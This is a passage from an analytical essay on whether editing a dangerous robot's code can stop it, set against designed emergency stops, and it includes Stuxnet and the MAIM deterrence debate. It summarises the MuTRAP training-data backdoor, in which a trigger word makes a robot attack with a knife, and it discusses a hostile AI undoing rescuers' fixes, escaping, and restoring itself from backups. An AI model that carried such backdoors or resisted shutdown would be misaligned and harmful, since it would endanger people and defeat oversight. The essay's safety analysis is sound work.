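Factory robots have had serious flaws too. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes one, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in the control software of Universal Robots, whose arms work alongside people. It let an attacker without a password run commands on the robot's controller. The attacker had to reach the controller over the network, and a particular remote service had to be switched on. Company firewalls normally block access from the internet, so the main danger came from inside the factory. Universal Robots fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1, which protects only the robots whose owners install it.

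By contrast, SharkNinja fixed a flaw in its Shark robot vacuums on its own servers in July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything. A maker may fix a known flaw overnight, or an owner may leave it open for years, so anyone planning to use one in an emergency can't count on it being there.

### How common the flaws are

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. The security company VicOne helped to build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives these results from the group's first analysis:

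| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| All records: attacker must touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robots only: network attack needs no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots only: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots only: possible serious effect on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

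In AI software, 90% of flaws had confirmed evidence of a fix, so robot makers appear to be much slower to fix theirs, or at least to announce fixes.

These figures describe known flaws, so they don't show what share of robots in use an outsider could take over. A badly made robot that researchers have studied closely may account for dozens of records, and a well-protected one for none. Researchers may also look harder for remote flaws, because those are the most serious. The last row is the group's own judgement and does not count actual attacks.

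Systematic evidence of this kind is still scarce, although Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues started an earlier collection in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019). One reason flaws survive may be that makers don't test for them. According to The Robot Report, VicOne said that conventional test plans may not cover the conditions a cyberattack creates. VicOne sells robot security, so it has an interest in saying this.

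Robots can also acquire dangerous behaviour before they leave the maker. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) summarises an attack called MuTRAP that researchers presented at IROS 2026, a robotics conference. They altered a small part of a robot's training data, which created a hidden component that one spoken or written word could activate. In a demonstration, the word made a robot use a knife to attack a stand-in for a human hand. Koetsier reports a success rate of nearly 100% across several models and says the main model looked normal in security checks, but he doesn't say how many trials the researchers ran.

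If the maker signed such a model without noticing, the robot's protections would keep out anyone who tried to remove the dangerous behaviour.

### What European law and ISO 10218 require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, malicious interference with the control system of a robot or other machine must not lead to a dangerous situation, according to Head Topics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化*, a Japanese news item about a robot trade fair.

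Annex III of the regulation requires makers to identify the software and data that a machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and to protect them adequately against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. These rules make no exception for well-meaning sabotage, which would also be intentional corruption. The rules apply to new products, so robots already on the market can remain as weakly protected as they are now.

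The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) covers connected products and software more broadly. It requires makers to protect programs, commands and settings against changes the user has not authorised, and to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. As adopted in 2024, the act applies in full from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting began on 11 September 2026. Cars and medical devices are exempt because other EU rules cover them.

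ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and it doesn't cover household robots, including humanoids.

If makers comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, robots sold in Europe from 2027 should be harder for a stranger to alter than many current ones. The Act's wording can be read as allowing changes that the user authorises, but not a robot that any bystander could alter.

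### The dilemma between protection and access

Protecting a robot's code and leaving it open each weaken the sabotage argument in a different place:

| Premise | Well-protected code | Open code |
|---|---|---|
| A small edit makes the software fail | Likely, because the robot rejects any altered file, but often only after a restart | Uncertain, because the altered code runs and may work normally |
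| Failed software leaves the robot harmless | Depends on the watchdog, firmware and brakes | Depends on the same parts, but an intruder may have switched off some safety checks |
| The rescuer can make the edit and get it to run in time | Almost never | Possible with the right tools and knowledge of the model |
| The robot stays disabled | Only until someone with access restores a signed copy | Only until anyone with access restores a working copy |

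A supporter of sabotage might accept the risks of open code for the sake of a chance to stop a dangerous robot. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often each kind of harm occurs. Let *r* be the number of robots per year that become dangerous and that only sabotage could stop, *s* the chance that sabotage works, and *a* the number of robots per year that attackers turn against people by using the opening. If each incident does equal harm, leaving the code open helps only when:

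*r* × *s* > *a*

Suppose one robot in a fleet of 10,000 becomes dangerous each year, and sabotage works with probability 0.66, as in the earlier illustration. Open code would then prevent about 0.66 incidents a year. One successful attack a year anywhere in the fleet would outweigh that benefit. An attack could also involve more than one robot. Laflamme showed that one compromised G1 EDU could take over another, although he tested this on only two robots in one room.

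The strongest case for leaving the code open is that a faulty update or a hostile AI system might make the whole fleet dangerous at once. In that year *r* would be 10,000, and an opening that let people stop even a tenth of the robots would be very valuable.

But if hostile software controls the robot, it has better access than the rescuer because it is already running on the machine. If the code is open, the software can change the safety checks, fix the flaw a rescuer would need or undo the rescuer's edit. Some industrial AI systems already have part of this access. In a SANS Institute survey, 26% of AI deployments in operation could send data or commands to industrial control systems, and another 26% of respondents weren't sure whether theirs could, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026).

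AI tools could also help the rescuer. The security firm IOActive (2026) argues that these tools have removed the need for specialist knowledge, which used to make robots hard to hack. An untrained person might be able to find a flaw that once required an expert. Time would still be a problem. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a UK government test, two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, but the faster one typically took about 15 hours. A robot's defences may be much weaker than that network's, but a person facing a moving robot may have only seconds, while an attacker can start days earlier.

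### A key for the owner or a public authority

One compromise is to let only a key holder, such as the owner or a public authority, change the robot's code. In an emergency, the key holder would sign a change that disables the robot, and the robot would install it.

This could work, but the change would have to be ready before the emergency, as would a disabling release from the maker. The maker would also have to build the robot to accept the key, and the key holder would need a connection to the robot. A remote shutdown system has much the same requirements.

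A robot that can verify a signed change to its code can also verify a signed command to stop. The command needs no restart, lets a walking robot put its foot down before it stands still, and leaves the program intact for investigators. A signed change would be better only if the control program ignored the command. But the updater often runs on the same computer, and whatever makes the control program ignore a command may affect the updater too. The maker could avoid this problem with a remotely operated emergency stop, in which a separate controller verifies the signed command and cuts off the motors without altering any code.

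Who holds the key also matters. A key held only by the owner won't help a stranger if the robot attacks while the owner is away, or anyone if the owner ordered the attack. A public authority could act against the owner's wishes, but it would have to learn of the danger, identify the robot and reach it over a network within minutes.

Two recent failures show how keys can end up with the wrong people. Before the July fix, Unitree's cloud service gave out the secret keys of individual robots without checking who owned them. Shark vacuums each had their own digital certificate, but anyone who took the certificate from one could use it to send commands to others in the same region. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the researcher who found this flaw saw replies of the kind associated with the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers in one region. There is no public evidence that criminals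 used the flaw.

Suppose 10,000 owners each have one robot with its own key, and thieves have a 5% chance of stealing any given key in a year. On average, they would gain control of 500 robots a year. If one authority holds a single key for the whole fleet and protects it equally well, the average is the same, but each year thieves have a 5% chance of gaining control of all 10,000 robots at once. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such theft is about 40%. An authority would presumably guard its key better than most owners do, but thieves would also try harder to steal it.

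The maker can limit the damage from a stolen key by making the key valid only for stopping the robots. A thief could then halt them, which could make a humanoid fall on someone, but could not steer them or switch off their collision detection. A key that authorises arbitrary changes to the code would allow all of this. A stop-only key works only if the maker has built a stop function for it to trigger.

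## How long does the damage last?

The fourth premise of the sabotage argument is that the robot stays disabled. Whether it does depends on what can restore its software and on who wants it running again. A robot that stops after its control code is corrupted may be working again before anyone has made it safe.

After an accident, an owner will usually leave the robot off until somebody finds out what went wrong. Recovery is mainly a problem when it happens automatically, or when a remote operator sees only that the robot has gone offline and sends it a working copy of the code. It is also a problem when the danger comes from the operator, or from an AI system that can change the robot's software.

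### Ways back to a working program

Different means of recovery undo different kinds of damage:

| Means of recovery | What it can undo | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from clean storage | Changes made only in memory | Loads the damage again if the stored file is also altered |
| Rollback to an earlier version | A version that fails to start | May keep a version that starts but behaves badly |
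| Backup | Lost or altered programs, settings and weights | Contains the same damage if somebody made it after the edit |
| Spare controller | Failure of one computer | Fails in the same way if it runs the same altered program |
| Another copy of the model | Loss of the weights on one machine | No help if every copy came from the altered file |
| Repair of the code | Damage for which no clean copy exists | Takes longer and may introduce new faults |

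Rollback, the automatic return to an earlier working version, is the fastest way to undo a change to stored software. In a common arrangement, the robot keeps two versions in separate storage areas, A and B. A robot that normally runs the version in B might switch to A after three failed starts in a row. If each start takes 40 seconds, it would be running again in less than three minutes.

This creates a conflict between the first and fourth premises. An edit that crashes the program at once is the surest way to make the software fail, but it is also the easiest for the robot to detect and undo. In the ten-line speed controller, the misspelled name in line 10 would cause three quick crashes and then a rollback. The plus sign in line 6 might survive because that program starts normally, but that edit makes the robot speed up. A saboteur can avoid the conflict by destroying both versions, which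 requires access to both storage areas.

Restoring a robot's software from a clean copy also restores any flaws the original software had. The robots that accepted harmful requests disguised as a film script were running intact software, so a backup would bring back the same weakness. If a temporary memory fault had made a robot dangerous, a clean copy would fix it, but so would an ordinary restart.

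### Repair without a clean copy

If no clean copy exists, someone has to find the edit and reverse it. A small edit makes this easier because a few changes could undo it.

The Python version of the speed controller, with the decimal point missing from the gain, is about 240 characters long. A repair tool programmed only to replace one missing character could try each of the 95 standard printable characters in every position, which makes about 23,000 candidates. At ten tests a second, it would finish in about 38 minutes. But Python reports the line number of the syntax error, so the tool could search only line 7, which has about 2,000 candidates and would take a little over three minutes.

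Automated program repair generally locates the fault, generates candidate corrections and tests each one. AI coding tools can shorten the search by reading the code and error message and proposing a few likely corrections. A human programmer would probably spot the fault in seconds.

The tests determine how good the repair is. Putting the decimal point back in the wrong place gives .05, which is also a valid number. The robot would then close only a twentieth of the gap to its target speed on each pass instead of half. Either repair would pass a test that allowed plenty of time. An automatically repaired robot may therefore run again but behave differently, which could be worse for the people near it than either the original robot or the broken one.

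Larger programs take much longer to search. A controller of 100,000 lines with 30 characters each would have about 285 million possible one-character insertions. Testing ten a second would take about 330 days, so the repairer needs an error message or some understanding of the code. Each test may also take minutes rather than a tenth of a second if it runs in a robot simulator.

Damage to learned weights is harder to repair, because no error message identifies a bad weight. Without a clean copy, the developers would have to retrain all or part of the model. But they nearly always have one, since they had to store the weights somewhere before installing them on the robot.

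A robot that runs only signed software will accept a clean backup, which already has a valid signature, but a repaired program needs the maker's approval. Restoring the old version is therefore much easier than installing any new one, including a saboteur's.

### One robot, a fleet and a model in several data centres

Sabotage is most likely to last on a single robot that keeps all its software on board and has no network connection. If somebody destroys every copy in its storage, the robot can't start until a person brings another. That could take days in a private home, but a factory with a spare controller might need only an hour.

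A robot in a connected fleet can get a clean copy of its code from the maker's or operator's server, outside the saboteur's reach. The server keeps a list of which version each robot should be running. If a robot reports the wrong version, or none, the server can send the right one again. If the altered file is on the server itself, the same connection spreads the damage, but the operator's staff can then withdraw the file once for all the robots.

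The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows the limits of central recovery. The company withdrew its faulty file 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many that had were crashing before they could download the correction, so people had to repair them one by one. According to CrowdStrike, the number of Windows machines online with its software did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July, ten days after the release.

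Robots that can no longer start or connect would need similar visits. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 robots would take 2,500 hours of work, or a little over six eight-hour days for 50 technicians. Few rescuers could disable that many robots, and a rescuer usually needs to stop only the one in front of them.

A large AI model is harder still to disable by damaging copies. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres. If a saboteur has probability *p* of destroying each copy, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all *n* copies is:

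*p*ⁿ

If a saboteur has an independent 95% chance of destroying each copy of a robot's control code, the chance of destroying every copy is about 60% with 10 copies and 0.6% with 100. One surviving copy is enough to replace the rest. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which can be copied in about two minutes at one gigabit per second. A one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. The hardware that runs the model may be harder to replace than the file.

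A robot that gets its plans from such a model over a network can also lose it more simply, if somebody breaks the connection.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet, a computer worm that altered industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, is the best-known case in which sabotaged control code did lasting damage. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. Stuxnet changed the output of the devices that control motor speed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian nuclear fuel centrifuges*. NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex* explains that the increases in speed raised the pressure on the rotor walls until centrifuges broke.

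The attack required long preparation. An earlier version was apparently active by late 2007, about two years before the main losses, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It closed valves in 6 of the 18 linked groups of centrifuges in one module, which would have affected about 980 of the module's 2,952 machines. It also took over the monitoring system so that the operators wouldn't notice. In a passage quoted by the Iran Times, the Institute said it thought the attackers knew the plant so well that they must have had inside help.

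Stuxnet is usually said to have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges. The figure comes from Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), who called their assessment in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* preliminary. They knew that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, and inferred that the machines had broken. This type of centrifuge often broke anyway, but not usually in such numbers. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". The figure is therefore a good estimate of how many centrifuges Iran replaced, but a less certain one of how many Stuxnet destroyed.

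Iran quickly replaced centrifuges after the Stuxnet attack. The Jerusalem Post's *'Iranian nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet'* reports that, over about six months, Iran removed more than a tenth of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges and then brought in hundreds of new ones. Israel National News, citing a Washington Post report, wrote that inspectors were expected to find production steady or slightly higher. Dawn reported that the Institute's follow-up analysis concluded the worm had helped slow the nuclear programme but had not stopped Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium.

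NTI reports that some Obama administration officials put the total delay at 18 months to two years, while other assessments stress the quick recovery. Both could be right, because a plant can return to its old output and still be behind where it would have been without the attack. Enrichment at Natanz also stopped temporarily in November 2010. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, called that halt mysterious and asked whether Stuxnet caused it, so the halt can't safely be counted as part of the damage.

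Stuxnet's lasting harm was to hardware. Restoring clean software could not repair broken rotors, and Iran had limited supplies of some of the metals it needed for new machines, according to CBS News. The attack also lasted because Stuxnet let the centrifuges keep running while it damaged them and hid the evidence from the people who could have intervened.

Someone trying to stop a dangerous robot needs it to stop immediately, and it doesn't matter if everybody notices. To do lasting damage through software alone, the saboteur would have to make the robot wreck its own motors, gears or cables. Alemzadeh and colleagues' surgical robot broke its own cables this way, but the sudden movement that broke them could also have injured anyone within reach.

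### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model. The confirmation followed widely shared posts on Chinese social media (Fortune, 2024).

ByteDance said the intern worked on advertising technology and "maliciously interfered" with training tasks for a research project. It dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university and industry associations, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. Heise online's *Rumors "greatly exaggerated"* reports that the company also said its central AI models were unaffected.

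The posts claimed much greater damage, saying that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train models, and had cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated. The rumours also varied. heise online gives the alleged loss as several million dollars, and Futurism mentions a story that the intern had stolen thousands of processors and gone to jail. Some commenters on ByteDance's statement disputed its version, but nobody has verified their claims either. ByteDance had an obvious reason to play down the damage, so the true cost is unknown.

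Both sides agree that an insider disrupted training, but the case gives no reliable figure for how long the disruption lasted. In general, that depends on how soon somebody notices. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. If they save one every three hours and discover the tampering at once, they lose at most three hours of work. If they discover it after 30 days, they may have to go back to a checkpoint from before it began and repeat a month of training. As at Natanz, sabotage wastes the most time when it lets the system keep running.

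### States that threaten to sabotage AI projects

Some researchers propose sabotage as a policy, aimed at AI projects rather than individual machines. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything, and gain complete dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They argue that if every state expects this response, none will try to build superintelligence.

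Sabotage could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists cyberattacks, corrupting a model during training and, at the extreme, destroying data centres or the AI chip supply chain. Only the milder steps resemble editing control code.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they hope to hold off dangerous development "for some years" while states set up a more stable system that they can verify. They don't claim that the damage would be permanent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects a MAIM regime to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making advanced AI easier to build. It adds that several years of deterrence might make the eventual systems less safe, partly because each state would police its rivals while wanting AI that strongly favours itself.

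The critics' most basic objection is that states couldn't do enough damage. Mazarr, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on a few weak points. Its data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

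The disagreement is partly about how quickly the target would recover. Mazarr wants countries to disperse their AI facilities, harden them and keep spares, so that no attack could do decisive damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They argue that protecting everything would take time and money away from development, so the threat of sabotage would slow a project even if nobody carried it out. That is probably true for the next few years, but a state that expects sabotage has good reason to pay for backups, which are much cheaper than new data centres.

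Another objection, from RAND's Iskander Rehman and his co-authors, concerns incentives. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that stopping voluntarily would cost a state about as much as being sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. A simple calculation makes the point clearer. Let *V* be the value of completing the project, *p* the chance that sabotage succeeds, and *C* any cost of the sabotage beyond the loss of the project. If stopping voluntarily is worth zero, continuing is worth:

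(1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *C*

When *C* is zero, continuing is better than stopping unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If *C* is a quarter of *V*, the threat deters only when *p* is above 80%. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can raise *C* in stages and steer a determined state towards less dangerous methods, so the policy can help even if the project continues. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the policy depend on escalation, which is the critics' main worry.

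States also need to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that counting chips and data centres may miss a breakthrough in algorithms. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state might attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one. Other critics worry that an AI project could improve itself within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections expect this to take months to years, and that poor information makes any race towards superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

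They are right that the problem would exist anyway. But unlike Mazarr's alternative of mutual restraint and resilience, a policy of threatening sabotage requires states to act on that poor information. Neither approach has had a real test.

### Destroying an AI system that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do about an AI system that was already out of control, had spread around the world and threatened human survival. It considers only drastic measures that one country might take quickly and with global reach. This RAND paper is a preliminary survey and reports no experiments.

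One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding could weaken the pulse tenfold. The explosions might also provoke nuclear retaliation. If the AI could restore itself from backups, he warns, people would have crippled the power and communications they needed to fight it.

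Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but might not work. One method targets the domain name system, which translates names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numbers directly. Cutting cables and closing exchange points would be slower and leave other routes open.

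Vermeer emphasises that even a successful internet shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and coordinate this work without the internet.

The remaining option is to use other software against the AI, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same computers and use up processing time, which might slow the AI down. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the rogue system and delete it. To succeed, the hunter/killer would need to break into computers as well as the rogue AI does, defeat it even as it adapts, and remain under human control.

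These requirements may conflict. Restrictions that keep the hunter under control could make it too weak to win, and removing them could create a second rogue AI. Vermeer counters that the hunter could use whole data centres openly, while its opponent might be limited to computers it could break into. He considers such tools more promising than a pulse or a shutdown but highly speculative. An off switch for the vermin raises a similar problem, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

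Vermeer left local measures out of his study, but he suggests that authorities who know where the AI is running would do better to cut power to those data centres or that region.

### What a delay is worth

The best defence of sabotage is that the damage, though temporary, only has to last until someone can make the situation safe by other means. If a robot stays still for two minutes, someone has time to disconnect its battery, lock it in or get everyone out of the building.

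This replaces the fourth premise with a weaker one. Let *D* be the time before the robot can act again and *F* the time people need to make it safe. The sabotage has done its job if:

*D* > *F*

A 160-second delay before the robot rolls back to a working version is long enough if someone can disconnect its power in 35 seconds, but too short if the robot is in a locked warehouse and the nearest person with a key is ten minutes away.

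The change makes the proposal more plausible but doesn't fix its other weaknesses. In the earlier illustration, each of the four premises held 90% of the time, so the plan worked about 66% of the time. If the robot is almost sure to stay still for long enough, say 99% of the time, the plan works about 72% of the time (0.9³ × 0.99), and most of the remaining risk comes from the other three premises.

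Code sabotage is probably most sensible when a moving robot is too dangerous to approach. Someone with remote access could stop the robot so that a person can reach it and cut the power. But that person doesn't know how long the robot will stay disabled, and may be standing beside it when it restarts. Leaving the area is safer when there is nobody left inside to protect.

Disconnecting a robot from the network before editing its code can make the delay last longer, because a server can't send it a clean copy. The robot could still roll back to a version stored on board, and disconnecting it also cuts off any rescuer who was relying on the same connection. If a robot gets its plans from a remote model and is designed to stop when the connection fails, disconnecting it may end the dangerous behaviour without any edit.

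Cutting the power is more reliable, but the outage lasts only while the people who caused it control the site. Many data centres have backup generators. After a later explosion at Natanz, Zetter reported in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that David Albright thought the saboteurs wanted to destroy centrifuges rather than just cut the power, which the operators could easily restore.

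With a widely distributed AI, *F* could be very long. Authorities would first have to work out what was happening. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need. Every copy found would then have to stay offline while people searched for the rest. A few minutes' delay would make almost no difference in this case, though it could decide the outcome in a room with one robot.

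## How sabotage compares with stops that are designed in

A person who sabotages a robot can only hope that it will stop, whereas the designer of an emergency stop has to show in advance how often it could fail. Engineers have standard methods for estimating this, which also give a rough idea of how much less reliable sabotage is.

### What makes a safeguard dependable

A safeguard must have a low probability of failure on demand and be independent of the thing it guards against, so that a fault that makes a robot dangerous doesn't also disable its stop. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends using different technologies, keeping equipment physically apart and giving safeguards their own utilities and test procedures. It also prefers simple solutions to complex ones.

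Somebody has to test the safeguard regularly, because a stop that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. The designers must know which state is safe for the machine and check that the stop produces it. The reset must also be controlled, so the machine stays stopped until a person has dealt with the danger and deliberately restarts it.

Sabotage is especially weak on independence, because an edit has to go through the robot's own computer, which may already be faulty. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors works without that computer.

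### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines four safety integrity levels. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the limits for safeguards that people need only occasionally:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | In other words |
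|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | Fewer than 1 failure in 10 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

If a machine would injure somebody once a year without a safeguard, a level 1 safeguard would reduce this to less than once in ten years, and a level 2 safeguard to less than once in a hundred years.

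A different scale, dangerous failures per hour, applies to safeguards that work continuously or are needed often. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* puts level 1 at between one failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million hours. According to HSE, the lowest rate anyone can claim for such a system is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

These numbers describe only part of what a level requires. IEC (2022) distinguishes random failures, which come from hardware wearing out, from systematic ones, which come from causes such as a wrong specification, a software error, a human mistake or a later modification. Engineers can estimate how often relays wear out by testing a large batch, but this method doesn't work for a software error, which causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur and only then. The level therefore also determines how rigorously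 developers have to specify, write and check the system.

Sabotage can fail from almost every systematic cause on IEC's list. The saboteur may misunderstand the program, pick the wrong line or work from an outdated version. An improvised edit couldn't qualify for any level, however likely it was to work, because nobody followed a process that would justify trusting it.

### How an emergency stop meets its target

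In a typical hard-wired emergency stop, a small current flows through the button's contacts whenever the machine is running. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart and interrupts the current. A safety relay then opens two heavy switches, called contactors, wired in series in the motors' power supply. Either one can cut the power alone. On an arm with spring-loaded brakes, the loss of power also applies the brakes.

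No step in this sequence depends on the robot's software. A broken wire or loose plug interrupts the current just as the button does, so these faults stop the machine instead of disabling the stop. The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that are either safe or detected. The relay raises this share by checking before each restart that both contactors opened. If one has welded shut, the other still cuts the power, and the relay prevents a restart.

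The button locks in when somebody presses it. Releasing it doesn't restart the machine, which needs a separate start command.

Cutting the power at once is wrong for some machines, so designers can give the control software a fixed time, perhaps one second, to bring the robot to a standstill before a timer cuts the power. The robot stops more gently if its software works, and loses power either way. This doesn't solve the problem for a humanoid that needs power to stay upright.

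For a stop with a single contactor, a common approximation gives the average probability of failure on demand:

probability ≈ *λ* × *T* ÷ 2

Here *λ* is the rate of dangerous faults that the system can't detect by itself, and *T* is the time between full tests. A fault is equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half that time. Suppose *λ* is two faults per million hours:

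| Time between tests | Probability of failure on demand | Level the number would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.088 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.0088 | 2 |
| 1 month | 0.00073 | 3 |

The equipment is the same in all three rows, so the whole improvement comes from testing. On the hourly scale, which machine builders often use, the same contactor would reach only level 1.

A second contactor helps a great deal if the two fail independently. With yearly tests, the probability that both have failed is about (*λ* × *T*)² ÷ 3, roughly 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of the faults have a cause that disables both at once, such as overheating in a shared cabinet, the probability rises to about 1 in 1,000. Shared causes then account for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk, which is why HSE emphasizes separation and different technologies.

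### The same calculation for sabotage

In Schulte and colleagues' experiments, 63.2% of random edits failed to compile or changed a program's tested behaviour. When Alemzadeh and colleagues introduced faults into a surgical robot, 13 of the 19 scenarios with an effect ended harmlessly. If both figures applied to the same robot, the chance that a random edit stopped it safely would be:

0.632 × 13/19 ≈ 0.43

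Out of 100 attempts, about 43 would stop the robot safely, 37 would do nothing and 20 would leave it moving in ways nobody intended. The probability of failure on demand would be about 57%, nearly six times the limit for level 1. It would be higher still if it included attempts in which the person can't get the edit to run or the robot recovers too soon.

The two figures come from different systems, so their product illustrates the method but does not estimate the success rate for any real robot. One set of experiments used ordinary programs such as search tools. The other used a robot with a watchdog and a separate safety controller, and the researchers chose faults they expected to be dangerous. The 63.2% also overstates sabotage's chances, because an edit that doesn't compile leaves the old program running.

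An expert who chooses the edit should do much better. Suppose the expert knows the robot well and has arranged remote access beforehand. With generous assumed values for each of the four premises, the plan works 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 74% of the time. The last column shows how often it would work if one premise were certain and the others stayed the same:

| Premise | Assumed probability | Overall success if this premise were certain |
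|---|---|---|
| The edit makes the software fail | 99% | 75% |
| The robot is then harmless | 95% | 78% |
| The edit runs in time | 80% | 93% |
| The robot stays disabled long enough | 99% | 75% |

The plan's success depends mostly on access. Finding a perfect edit would raise the success rate by less than one percentage point, while perfect access would raise it by almost 19 points and bring the plan within the numerical limit for level 1. A stranger with a 1% chance of getting past a well-protected robot's defences would succeed less than 1% of the time, even with the expert's other advantages.

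Even with perfect access, sabotage would not meet Level 2, because at least one of the other three premises fails about 7% of the time. Meeting Level 2's failure limit would require each of the four premises to hold about 99.75% of the time.

Sabotage could serve as a backup to the emergency stop. If the stop fails once in 100 demands and the expert's plan fails about once in four, both fail together only about once in 390, provided their failures are independent. This assumes that the expert is on hand whenever the stop fails and still has time to act. A second contactor would provide more protection without either condition. HSE also warns that a failing control system can create more demands on the safeguards around it. A bad edit could do this by turning a robot that was only behaving oddly into one that somebody urgently needs to stop.

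### Why sabotage is hard to test

A factory can test an emergency stop by pressing the button and then restart the machine a minute later. Testing sabotage means corrupting the robot's control code, watching what the robot does and restoring the code before the next trial. If the corrupted code causes a violent movement, the robot may need repairs as well.

Operators of industrial plants have a similar problem testing large emergency valves, because closing one completely can halt production. Between full tests, they can move the valve partway to confirm that it isn't stuck. An edit to a robot's control code has no obvious equivalent, since making half the change may do nothing or something quite different. A saboteur could practise on a simulator or a spare robot, but the results would apply only as far as these match the robot in use.

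Showing that sabotage works reliably would also take many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a method fails less than once in ten attempts, a tester needs 29 successes in a row. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 takes 299. Makers of safety relays can combine results from thousands of identical units over many years, but someone planning to sabotage one kind of robot would have to run nearly all the trials personally.

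A software update can make those trials worthless. Suppose somebody has tested a plan to disable the ten-line speed controller by deleting line 9, which sends commands to the motor. The maker then adds one line at the top of the program, so the old line 8, which limits each change in speed to 0.2, becomes line 9. Following the tested plan now removes that limit and leaves the robot running, with larger jumps in speed than before. In a compiled program, an update can shift every instruction after the change in the same way.

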